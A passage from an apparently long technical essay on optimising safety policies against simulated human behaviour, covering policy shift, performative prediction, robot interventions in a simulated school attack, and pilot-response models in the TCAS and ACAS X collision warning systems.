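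An *ensemble* is a set of models fitted to the same problem with different samples of the data or different starting points. Where their predictions differ, the prediction is doubtful. Using an ensemble takes more computing, but this matters little for a simulator as fast as the school one. The larger weakness is that models with the same assumptions can all make the same wrong prediction. Ten versions of the school simulator would all add up the effects of two robots in a room, because they use the same formula.

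*Pessimism* penalises uncertainty by replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \kappa u$, where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about a state and action, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with familiar and unusual policies, subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate lowers the best unusual one from 17.0 to 9.0 and the best familiar one from 12.2 to 10.2. The team now correctly chooses the familiar policy. But it had to know how unreliable each group's estimates were, and a model's estimated uncertainty can be low even when its predictions about situations absent from its training data are wrong. Pessimism also favours what people have already tried, so it would discourage sending both robots to one floor, even if that would save lives.

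*Robust optimisation* looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set of plausible simulators:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; J_\theta(\pi)$$

Scoring a policy by its worst case suits safety systems better than using an average, because a policy that works in most versions and fails badly in one will score poorly. The drawback is that it favours cautious policies. If the set $\Theta$ includes an attacker who ignores robots entirely, all strategies have the same worst case and the method can't choose between them.

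*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to fitting the simulator. One algorithm searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and another adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. This focuses the fitting on errors that affect decisions, instead of treating all predictions equally. But it requires some evidence of how the policies perform in reality. For school robots, that evidence could come only from more virtual-reality sessions, and the participants would still differ from real attackers.

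Shorter plans can also limit the damage, since errors have less time to accumulate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead, takes one step and plans again. On a standard task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted and actual returns were close, which suggests that the method wasn't exploiting the model's errors. But a short plan may miss delayed effects, such as running out of a season's allowance of heat alerts because too many were issued early.

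*Fine-tuning* continues the training on real data. It can correct errors that nobody anticipated, but it exposes people to a policy that is still being trained. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) reduce this danger for machines with a backup controller. It takes over when the system approaches the edge of a safe region and returns control once the system is well inside. They tested it on a real four-legged robot. The backup controller relies on a physical model of the machine and a precise definition of unsafe states, and neither is available for a person with a gun.

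A safer version for people is to alternate between making new recordings and retraining the policy in an updated simulator, as with the table-tennis robot and as Carroll and colleagues suggest for *Overcooked*. But 30 participants would supply only 30 episodes per round, compared with the 15,000 that training required. That is enough to detect a large error in the simulated effect of the policy, but not to retrain the policy from scratch.

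### Variation between people and doubt about the model

McClurg and Wagner suggest that their simulator already includes one of these remedies. They write that variability in the participant data "naturally induces a form of domain randomization", because it exposes the policy to a range of plausible behaviour.

The claim is partly right. The simulated attacker's route and length of stay differ between attacks, so the policy can't succeed by memorising one sequence of events. But the simulator's free-running attacks vary less than the recorded ones, so their coverage is incomplete.

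But all these draws come from one fitted model. Training with it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[\text{reward} \mid \hat\theta, \xi\bigr]$$

where $\xi$ stands for the chance events in an attack and $\hat\theta$ for the fitted parameters, which never change. Domain randomisation would vary $\theta$ as well. The difference is like that between rolling a die many times and not knowing whether the die is fair. More rolls of a simulated fair die reveal nothing about the real one.

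The fitted parameters are far from certain. The recorded sessions with robots had 11.2 fewer victims on average than those without, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 16. Yet all 15,000 training episodes used the same estimate of the robots' effect.

Varying that estimate would be a start, but it would hardly change which strategy is chosen. The simulator's formula makes the number of victims prevented proportional to the coefficient $k$, so halving $k$ everywhere roughly halves the benefit of every strategy and leaves their ranking the same. Uncertainty about $k$ therefore matters much more for deciding whether the robots are worth buying than for deciding where to send them.

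A different form of model could change how the strategies rank. If a second robot in the same room adds nothing to the effect of the first, there is much less reason to send both to one floor. If the robots' influence fades more slowly with distance, pursuit has less advantage over staying put. And if attackers avoid robots, a robot standing at the entrance to a crowded area might protect more people than one that follows the attacker. To randomise over these possibilities, McClurg and Wagner would have to write several response models and train across them. Their participants met one robot per floor, so the variation between participants doesn't show which of these assumptions would hold.

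## How people change their behaviour in response to the intervention

A simulator can accurately reproduce the behaviour in its recordings and still mispredict behaviour under a new policy, because the policy may change what people do. *Policy shift* is the change in human behaviour, or in the situations people reach, when a new policy replaces the one in use during data collection. It can happen in four ways. The new policy may put people in situations that nobody recorded. People may also get used to the intervention and stop reacting, work out how to defeat it, or rely on it too much and take less care.

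### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used models fitted to past data to compare tax and monetary policies. Such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is what the government does, $e_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ holds the numbers that describe how people and companies behave. To compare policies, economists changed $x_t$ and kept $\theta$ fixed.

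In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected that the parameters $\theta$ of an econometric model aren't fixed. People decide what to spend and invest partly based on what they expect the government to do, so $\theta$ depends on the policy rule the government follows. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model could therefore forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

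One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies expected every tax change to be permanent. But a company that expects the credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. He considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. In his simplified model, switching it on raises the amount of equipment companies want about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts.

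Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that it had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy, but Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test can't detect the problem in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that old estimates may also hold for a while if the change is so small that people are slow to notice it. That argument might apply to a health app that starts sending its prompts ten minutes later, but it doesn't apply to a robot that fills a school corridor with smoke.

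### A warning that people learn to ignore

Suppose a river town has 10 high-risk days a year, 5 of which bring a flood, and 40 moderate-risk days, 2 of which bring a flood. Each flood endangers 1,000 people. The warning service has always issued warnings only on high-risk days. Suppose also that residents follow warnings about as often as past warnings have proved right, so half of them follow the current warnings.

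A simulator fitted to these records assumes that half of the residents will follow any warning. It predicts that also warning on moderate-risk days would bring 3,500 people a year to safety instead of 2,500. But only 7 of the 50 warnings would then precede a flood, so compliance would fall to 14 per cent and 980 people a year would reach safety.

| Rule (invented example) | Warnings | Floods warned of | Original simulator (50% comply) | Reality, once people adjust | Refitted simulator (14% comply) |
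|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk days only | 10 | 5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 700 |
| All 50 days | 50 | 7 | 3,500 | 980 | 980 |

The simulator was exactly right about the old rule, so testing it on held-out records from when that rule was in force would not have revealed the problem. A short trial might also miss the problem. If compliance started at 50 per cent and moved halfway to its new level each year, the new rule would bring 3,500 people to safety in the first year, 2,240 in the second and 1,610 in the third.

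Refitting the simulator to the new data doesn't correct the mistake. The simulator now assumes 14 per cent compliance under either rule, so warning on all 50 days still looks better, by 980 to 700. The service keeps the worse rule, and each year's data match the simulator's predictions.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If using a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to data with distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, its *performative risk* is

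$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error on a case $Z$. The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, allowing for the fact that each model leads to different data. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data that result from its own use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. In the flood example, warning on all 50 days is stable, but warning only on high-risk days is optimal.

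Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model close to the optimal one if small changes to the model cause only small changes in behaviour and the error measure has suitable mathematical properties. This result does not apply to the flood service, because the service chooses between two very different rules.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to policies that change the rewards and the probability of each next state. Their method also retrains until the policy is stable. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that later methods also aimed for a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

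The original theory also assumes that a model has the same effect whenever someone deploys it, which leaves out gradual habituation. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) fits the flood example better because the environment it models depends on its own previous state as well as on the current policy.

### Two robots on one floor

In the school simulator's best-scoring strategy, both robots could follow the attacker from floor to floor. The experiment kept one robot on each floor, so this strategy leads to situations that nobody recorded. The strategy's 43.6 per cent reduction in victims is therefore an extrapolation, even if the simulator is accurate for a single robot.

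Moving both robots to one floor could also change where the attacker goes. In the experiment, a participant who took the stairs left one robot behind and came within reach of another. With both robots on his floor, he could take the stairs to escape them for a while and reach people with no robot nearby. The simulated attacker never takes this opportunity, because the robots don't affect his choice of route.

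The simulator lets the experiment's robot use the stairwells, but McClurg based the robot on the Ranger Mini 2.0, a wheeled machine that would need a lift to change floors.

### Attackers who adapt and students who trust the robot

Each participant spent only five minutes with the robots, so part of the effect may have come from surprise. A real attacker might be more familiar with them. McClurg suggests using robots that already do another job in the school, such as cleaning, and activating them in an emergency. A student who planned an attack could have walked past them every day for months, though probably without seeing them use the siren and smoke.

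The simulator does not model habituation. The worked example held the scale factor $\alpha$ in the response model at 0.8, but in the simulator $\alpha$ rises during an attack as smoke builds up, so the simulated robots tend to become more effective the longer they are present. It is plausible that the smoke's effect grows as it builds up, but an attacker might also learn to shoot through it or walk out of it.

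Deliberate countermeasures are a greater concern, because an attacker wants the robots to fail. McClurg acknowledges that an attacker "could learn to ignore the robot, or simply destroy it", and proposes studying this in future experiments. The simulated attacker can do neither, although some participants did shoot at the robots. Participants who faced robots also fired almost as many shots in total as those who did not, so part of the benefit may come from robots drawing bullets that would otherwise have hit people. That part would end once the robot stopped working. An attacker could also disable the surveillance cameras, which the robots depend on to find him.

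A policy trained against an attacker with fixed habits can become predictable. Suppose an attack in a school's east wing causes 10 victims, or 6 if a robot is there, and an attack in the west wing causes 8, or 4 with a robot. If all the recorded attackers chose the east wing, training in the simulator will produce a policy that always keeps the robot there, with a predicted 6 victims. An attacker who knows this will go west and cause 8. If the robot is instead randomly placed in the east wing 75 per cent of the time, the expected number is 7 whichever wing he chooses. This random policy looks worse in the simulator, by 7 victims to 6, so training against fixed habits would not select it. McClurg suggests planning methods that keep the robots unpredictable.

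Over-reliance affects the people the robots are meant to protect. McClurg warns that a robot could give students a false sense that they can escape. A student who leaves a locked classroom because a robot has gone past may be in more danger than before. The simulator can't represent this mistake, because it has no individual students who decide what to do. Even in the virtual-reality experiment, the students followed a script and didn't react to the robots. False alarms and pranks, which McClurg also lists as risks, could instead teach students to ignore a real emergency.

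### When people take over from a robot

Recent work on robots that learn from human corrections shows how a wrong model of people's responses can affect research. A supervisor watches the robot practise and takes over the controls when something goes wrong. Here the human intervenes rather than the machine, but researchers have the same reason to simulate the human, since real supervision is slow and expensive.

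*Q-OIL*, published in November 2026, compared common assumptions about supervisors with a pilot study. Eight people with experience of operating robots remotely each supervised three simulated tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. People tended to step in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had moved further away. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not the person took over, contrary to an earlier model in which people take over when that action is poor.

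Their corrections were also imperfect. On average, the task took 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a corrective action as after the best available one, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations recorded in advance. In 30.1 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. Still, depending on the participant, between 52 and 70 per cent of corrections were better than what the robot was about to do.

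*Q-OIL* then tested whether the choice of simulated supervisor changes which learning method looks best. Four people each supervised six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. These runs gave a ranking of the methods by final success rate. Three simulated supervisors repeated the comparison. One took over when progress stalled, one when the latest action was poor, and one at random but as often as the people did. Their corrections were equally imperfect, so they differed mainly in when they took over.

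The six methods ranked in the same order with the progress-based supervisor as with real people, but not with the other two supervisors. The supervisor that reacted to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, a method that copies the corrections, while random takeovers improved the results of another method, HIL. A researcher using either of these two supervisors could have spent months developing a method that works less well with people.

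Methods that copy corrections were competitive when the simulated supervisor was perfect, but with less skilled supervisors they fell behind the paper's own method, which uses corrections only as hints about what to try.

An exact match on six methods is encouraging, but it comes from four people and two tasks, and more runs could change the order of methods with similar scores. The progress-based model also predicts individual takeovers poorly. It predicted 61 per cent of them in held-out data, but only 17.5 per cent of its predicted takeovers were real. It may be good enough for ranking methods but not for training a robot that must anticipate when a particular person will step in.

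Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, started from a different idea, that people act on what they expect the robot to do. Someone who sees a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass jar will probably take over, but may wait if the jar is plastic. In the model, the probability of taking over in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\Bigl(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr] - c\Bigr)$$

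where $a_h$ is the action the person would take, $Q$ is the value of an action, $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. People step in when their own action seems better than what they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort.

In the simulated tests of MILE, the supervisors took over according to this same model, which gave the method an advantage. The study with real people is better evidence. Ten participants supervised a robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole, and MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model considers only the current state and so can't fully represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes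 that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

*Q-OIL* did not include MILE's supervisor in its ranking test, so its results don't show that using that supervisor would have led to the wrong choice of method. The two accounts may be compatible, because a person who watches a robot make no progress could come to expect worse from it, which in MILE's terms makes a takeover more likely. MILE's mental model could also represent growing trust if it changed as the person watched. The progress-based supervisor uses fixed thresholds, so it can't simulate a person becoming complacent as the robot improves.

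### Data that would identify the response

To learn how people adapt to an intervention, researchers have to randomise the rule for when it is used, not just each use of it. If the flood service randomly decided whether to send each warning, it would learn how much one more warning helps at the current level of trust. To learn how trust changes, it would have to randomly assign whole towns to different warning rules and follow them for several years.

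*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the effect of introducing a system from the effect of replacing one version with another. Comparing sessions with and without robots measures only the effect of introducing them. To find out whether robots should change floors, McClurg and Wagner would have to assign some participants to face two robots on one floor and others to face one robot on each floor.

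That experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference the simulator predicts between the two strategies. The predicted difference is 3.2 victims, while the totals in the robot sessions had a standard deviation of 13.7.

Repeated sessions would reduce the number of people needed. If each person tried both arrangements and their two totals had a correlation of 0.5, about 150 people in total would be enough. But people would also learn between sessions, so the researchers would have to randomise the order and have a separate group face the same arrangement every time to measure habituation directly. As a first check, which needs no new participants, McClurg and Wagner could compare existing logs of sessions with and without robots minute by minute to see whether the robots' effect fades.

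Following the same people over time also makes it possible to fit the simulator better. *Economic World Model* (2026), which simulates households, warns that a model can match people's decisions and still fail to predict how those decisions adjust when conditions change. It therefore fits both each household's decisions and the changes in them. The school data include only one session per participant, so they can't be used this way.

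To find countermeasures, researchers need *adversarial role-play*, in which participants try to defeat the intervention. The researchers could explain how the robots choose where to go, let participants damage them, and pay a bonus for getting past them. A second group that isn't given the explanation would show how much the knowledge helps. Finding no countermeasure would be weaker evidence than finding one, because even if none of 30 participants succeeded, as many as 10 per cent of similar people might still be able to.

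Lucas thought policymakers should tell citizens the rule they plan to apply, because people's reactions are easier to predict when they understand it. A flood service can publish its rule, but a school that published the rule its robots follow would help an attacker. Designers can instead tell the rule only to role-play participants and study how they respond. The results would still show an attacker how to defeat the robots, and McClurg and Wagner already limit the release of their data and code because of possible misuse.

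## Aircraft collision warnings and models of pilot response

Collision warnings for airline pilots are the most mature case of a safety policy optimised against a model of human behaviour. Pilots, unlike school attackers, want the intervention to work, and radars have recorded tens of thousands of their responses to the warnings. Even so, estimates of how much the warnings help depend heavily on how designers assume pilots will respond.

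### Two generations of warning system

All large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude, and estimates the time until the closest approach. If that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must follow it even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

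Advisories are rare. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites an estimate of one advisory every 7,259 flight hours in the busiest European airspace. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, 36.5 per cent had received an advisory in the previous five years.

Experts wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, assuming that a pilot begins to respond after five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft at 0.25 g. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports a conference talk by an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who said that more than 80 per cent of alerts concern aircraft that are already safely and intentionally separated, and that very few people understand the rules well enough to change them.

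In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction on the same displays. It differs mainly in how it chooses them. Every second it estimates where the aircraft are and how they are moving, looks up the expected penalty for each possible advisory in a table, and picks the advisory with the lowest.

### How the table is computed

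*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes an early form of the method. It models an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process with one-second steps. The state includes the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it. A near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) carries a penalty of 1. Issuing a first advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, reversing it adds another 0.01, and strengthening it (telling the pilot to climb or descend faster) adds 0.009. With these penalties, an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point.

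*Dynamic programming* finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the end. Let $J_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ seconds left before the aircraft meet horizontally, and then acting as well as possible. At $k=0$ the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. For each earlier second,

$$J_k(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\min_{a'} J_{k-1}(s',a')$$

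where $C$ is the immediate cost of the action and $P$ is the probability of each next state, which depends on the pilot model. The calculation covers hundreds of thousands of states, but it took between 2.5 and 11.5 minutes on a computer, and an aircraft only has to look up the results. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for "descend", 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for "climb", so the system told the pilot to descend.

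This is planning in a known model, a close relative of reinforcement learning. The model contains all the probabilities, so the program doesn't have to discover by trial and error what each action does. Its policy therefore avoids the sampling noise of trial and error, but errors in the model affect it just as much. People also use trial and error to choose the costs. According to Stroeve, the ACAS Xa designers repeatedly simulated the finished logic, judged its behaviour and adjusted the costs, and the list of costs grew considerably.

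### Planning for pilots who respond late

Earlier versions of the method assumed that pilots respond to every advisory in the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead gave the simulated pilot a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second. The probability of a delay of $d$ seconds is then

$$P(d) = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{d}, \qquad d = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The average delay is five seconds, as in the TCAS rules, but 16 per cent of pilots take ten seconds or more.

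In an invented example, a pilot must start climbing at least 10 seconds before the closest approach to avoid a near collision. A system that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond can wait until 15 seconds before the closest approach to issue an advisory, in case the danger passes first. If delays actually follow the formula, a third of pilots will start too late. Issuing the advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach would reduce that to about 5 per cent.

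The pilot model must also specify how the pilot responds when the advisory changes. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two versions, *linear* and *quadratic*, named after how fast the number of states grows with the number of advisories. In both, the pilot has a one-in-four chance of switching immediately to the new advisory. A pilot who doesn't switch stops following advisories for the time being in the linear model, but continues the old manoeuvre in the quadratic model.

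This assumption affects the advice the system gives. Suppose the system has told a pilot to descend, and the descent now looks too slow. Under the linear model, a pilot told to descend faster will probably stop descending, so the stronger instruction is never worth giving in the situations the paper illustrates. Under the quadratic model, the pilot will at least keep descending, so the stronger instruction is sometimes best. The quadratic model also makes the system reverse a bad advisory in more situations, because a pilot who misses the change will continue in the wrong direction.

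The researchers tested each policy on half a million simulated encounters with an aircraft that had no collision avoidance system.

| System | Near collisions per million encounters: fixed response | Linear model | Quadratic model | Encounters with an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed response | 57.8 | 140 | 93.1 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for the linear model | 58.6 | 71.9 | 64.5 | 12.9% |
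| Optimised for the quadratic model | 72.8 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |

The policy optimised for a fixed response did well with pilots who responded that way, but had 142 per cent more near collisions with pilots who followed the linear model. The policy optimised for the linear model had about half as many near collisions with those pilots. It was also about as good when pilots responded in the fixed way, since the difference between 57.8 and 58.6 is much smaller than the statistical error of about 10 per cent. However, this more robust policy issued advisories in 12.9 per cent of encounters, compared with 11.5 per cent for the other policy.

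All three optimised policies beat TCAS in every test. However, the simulation had no sensor errors, and the designers invented all the simulated pilots. They chose the one-in-six chance to give the right average delay and did not fit it to recorded delays. The model also implies that only about 6 per cent of pilots would fail to start responding within 15 seconds, but radar recordings suggest the real figure is much higher.

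### Which advisories pilots follow

Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. They considered only encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute.

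By this measure, pilots complied 56 per cent of the time. When the aircraft were approaching parallel runways, the rate was 45 per cent. In all other encounters it was 62 per cent (58 per cent for climb advisories and 69 per cent for descend advisories). An earlier study of US radar data estimated 41 per cent for climb and 59 per cent for descend.

Pilots may reasonably ignore an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it, as they often can on parallel approaches. Compliance was lowest, at 4.4 per cent, when pilots descending towards one of two parallel runways were told to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

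The highest rate, 99.98 per cent, is almost no evidence of whether pilots were following the advisory. It applies to aircraft that were already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute when they received a descend advisory, so they met the 400-foot threshold by carrying on as before.

A simulator that uses the average compliance rate in every encounter underestimates the risk of collision if pilots are less likely to respond when a response is most needed to avoid one. In the following invented example, pilots always avoid a collision if they respond to the warning.

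| Encounters | Number | Pilots who respond | Collision risk if ignored | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 500 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Dangerous | 500 | 30% | 2% | 7.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% on average | 1.05% on average | 7.05 |

A simulator that applies the average response rate of 60 per cent everywhere predicts $1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.0105 = 4.2$ collisions, which is 40 per cent too low. If $r$ is the probability of a response and $q$ the risk when the pilot ignores the advisory, the true average risk is

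$$\mathbb{E}[(1-r)\,q] = (1-\bar r)\,\bar q - \operatorname{Cov}(r,q)$$

where bars mark averages. The covariance is negative when response is lower in more dangerous encounters, so subtracting it adds to the risk. In the example it adds 2.85 collisions per thousand encounters. If pilots responded more often in dangerous encounters, the average would overestimate the risk instead.

Londner and Moss used nearly four million simulated encounters with TCAS to measure the error from assuming that pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. They first estimated a separate probability of response for each encounter, using a Bayesian network built from radar data. It took into account the type of advisory, the aircraft's vertical speed, the distance to the other aircraft and whether the advisory opposed the current motion. They then repeated the calculation using the average probability,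 66 per cent, for every encounter. They compared the *risk ratio*, which is the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 21 per cent higher with the encounter-specific probabilities when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11 per cent higher when only one did.

The direction of this result depends on whether pilots respond less in dangerous encounters, which can't be determined from the data. Recorded encounters are rarely dangerous, so Londner and Moss had to apply compliance rates from mostly harmless encounters to simulated near collisions. They point out that some of the lowest rates come partly from aircraft on parallel courses, where pilots could probably see each other. The simulation applied the same rates to aircraft flying head-on, whose pilots might respond much more often. The radar data don't include what the pilots could see, so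 the figure of 21 per cent may be too high.

A single average can also lead to the wrong advisory. Suppose the chance of a near collision is 50 per cent if the pilot ignores an advisory, 2 per cent if the pilot follows a climb advisory, and 5 per cent if the pilot follows a descend advisory. If pilots follow each kind 62 per cent of the time, the risk is 20 per cent with "climb" and 22 per cent with "descend", so "climb" is better. With the separate rates of 58 per cent for "climb" and 69 per cent for "descend", the risks are 22 and 19 per cent, so "descend" is better.

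But building those two rates directly into the policy would be unwise. Excluding parallel approaches, 34 per cent of climb advisories opposed the aircraft's current motion, compared with 19 per cent of descend advisories. Part of the difference in compliance therefore comes from the situations in which TCAS issued each kind, as with the heat alerts that went out mainly on hot days. If a new system told more climbing pilots to descend, we should not expect 69 per cent of them to comply.

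### Thirty billion flight hours and two kinds of pilot

Near collisions are so rare that even years of radar recordings contain too few to test a new system. Engineers therefore use an *encounter model*, which learns from radar data how aircraft approach each other and generates new encounters with similar features. It can produce many dangerous encounters, and analysts give these little weight because such encounters seldom happen. This way, a simulation of short encounters can represent a very long period of flying.

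EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, used this method to compare ACAS Xa with the current version of TCAS. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes an encounter model built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. The simulated encounters were equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. Where a recorded aircraft had received an advisory, the team removed the advisory's effect from the flight path, because otherwise the "untreated" encounters would already have contained pilots' reactions to TCAS, a form of policy shift.

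When all pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa improved safety by 16 to 24 per cent compared with TCAS. When one of the two pilots did not, the improvement was about 47 per cent. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories. However, TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots followed it, although EUROCONTROL judged this difference small compared with the overall benefit. ACAS Xa issued advisories in only 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. In the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing advisories.

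The thirty billion hours included many kinds of encounter but only two kinds of pilot. One kind responded exactly as international standards assume, after five seconds and with a fixed acceleration, and the other never responded. EUROCONTROL notes that its software could represent more complex pilots, but did not use them in this validation.

To estimate the risk at a response rate $R$ between these extremes, validation studies have used a weighted average:

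$$P_R = R\,P_{\text{both respond}} + (1-R)\,P_{\text{one ignores}}$$

The formula leaves out encounters in which both pilots ignore their advisories. If each pilot independently does so 10 per cent of the time, both will do so in 1 per cent of encounters, and neither system can help in those cases. The formula also leaves out pilots who respond late, weakly, or only to a second advisory.

The response data come from TCAS. If ACAS Xa issues 60 per cent fewer advisories, pilots might trust it more and follow it more often than they have followed TCAS. EUROCONTROL mentions the opposite risk, that pilots may learn to ignore advisories after many false alerts.

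### Varying the simulated pilots

Stroeve's 2023 study used *Monte Carlo simulation*, running each encounter many times with random variations in pilots' behaviour and sensor errors. In all the encounters below, the aircraft were on course for a near collision. The ranges cover both TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa, across four types of flight path.

| Simulated pilots | Near collisions per 1,000 encounters |
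|---|---|
| Both respond as the standard assumes | 0 to 3.9 |
| Each may change their mind when a new advisory arrives | 1.2 to 9.5 |
| Each decides once whether to follow advisories | 10.3 to 21.1 |

Pilots' behaviour made much more difference than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa, partly because of the assumptions. Pilots who decide only once were assumed to have a 10 per cent chance of ignoring every advisory, so both pilots ignored every advisory in 10 of every 1,000 encounters, whichever system they had. Still, the result is a useful correction to comparisons that consider only perfect pilots, because getting more pilots to follow advisories could prevent more collisions than improving the advisories.

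In the simulations, ACAS Xa could also be more sensitive than TCAS to ordinary variation in pilots' responses. When pilots always responded but varied in how quickly and strongly they did so, near collisions in encounters that involved turns or changes in vertical speed rose by 34 to 600 per cent with ACAS Xa and by 13 to 30 per cent with TCAS. The percentages for ACAS Xa are large partly because it had so few near collisions before this variation was introduced. It remained safer than TCAS except in encounters that combined turns with changes in vertical speed.

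A slow response can be worse than none. *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a later paper by Stroeve, describes an encounter between two aircraft with ACAS Xa. They passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded in the standard way, and 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded late, ACAS Xa reversed its instruction just as the pilot began to follow the first one, and the aircraft nearly collided. A weighted average of the results for standard and non-responding pilots can't reveal this kind of failure.

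Stroeve suspects that the designers tuned ACAS Xa too closely to their own simulations. Validation studies usually simulated perfect altimeters and added the measurement errors afterwards, so an error could change the final distance between the aircraft but not the advisory. When Stroeve included the errors in the simulation, the estimated risk in encounters with horizontal turns rose by 63 per cent for ACAS Xa but only 5.6 per cent for TCAS. Tuning to a simplified test would be a mild form of model exploitation, but this is only a possible explanation because nobody retuned the system to see whether the difference would disappear. ACAS Xa also started out far safer than TCAS in these encounters, with about 0.05 near collisions per 1,000 compared with 2.

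### What certification examines

The published standard for ACAS Xa specifies its algorithms, and manufacturers receive the finished tables. The standard doesn't include the pilot model or the penalties that the designers used to compute those tables. Regulators therefore check the pilot model only indirectly, by asking whether the finished system performs at least as well as TCAS.

This has some logic. The model is used only to design the system, and a system built on a crude model can still issue advisories that are safe for real pilots to follow, as the results for the one-in-six pilot suggest. Every pilot model is also inaccurate to some degree, so a regulator who rejected all inaccurate models could not approve any system.

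But there is also a good case for examining the model directly. A comparison with TCAS covers only the conditions in the test, and if the test rests on the same wrong assumption about pilots as the design, the system will pass. Comparing the model's predictions with recorded flights could reveal the error and would indicate which parts of the table to distrust. For example, a regulator could compare predicted and recorded delays separately for climb and descend advisories. Without the model, it would also be hard to tell which entries to change if pilots later behaved differently.

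Stroeve recommends that approval tests use different models of pilots and sensors from those used in design, for the same reason that machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from training data. Monte Carlo simulation of varied pilots can provide such a test, but it doesn't replace direct checks of the model, because the simulated pilots also need to be supported by evidence. For instance, recordings from 79 advisories on European airliners support an average response delay of about five seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. This delay varies much less than in the one-in-six model, but 79 cases are too few to show how often very long delays occur.

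### Where ACAS X stands

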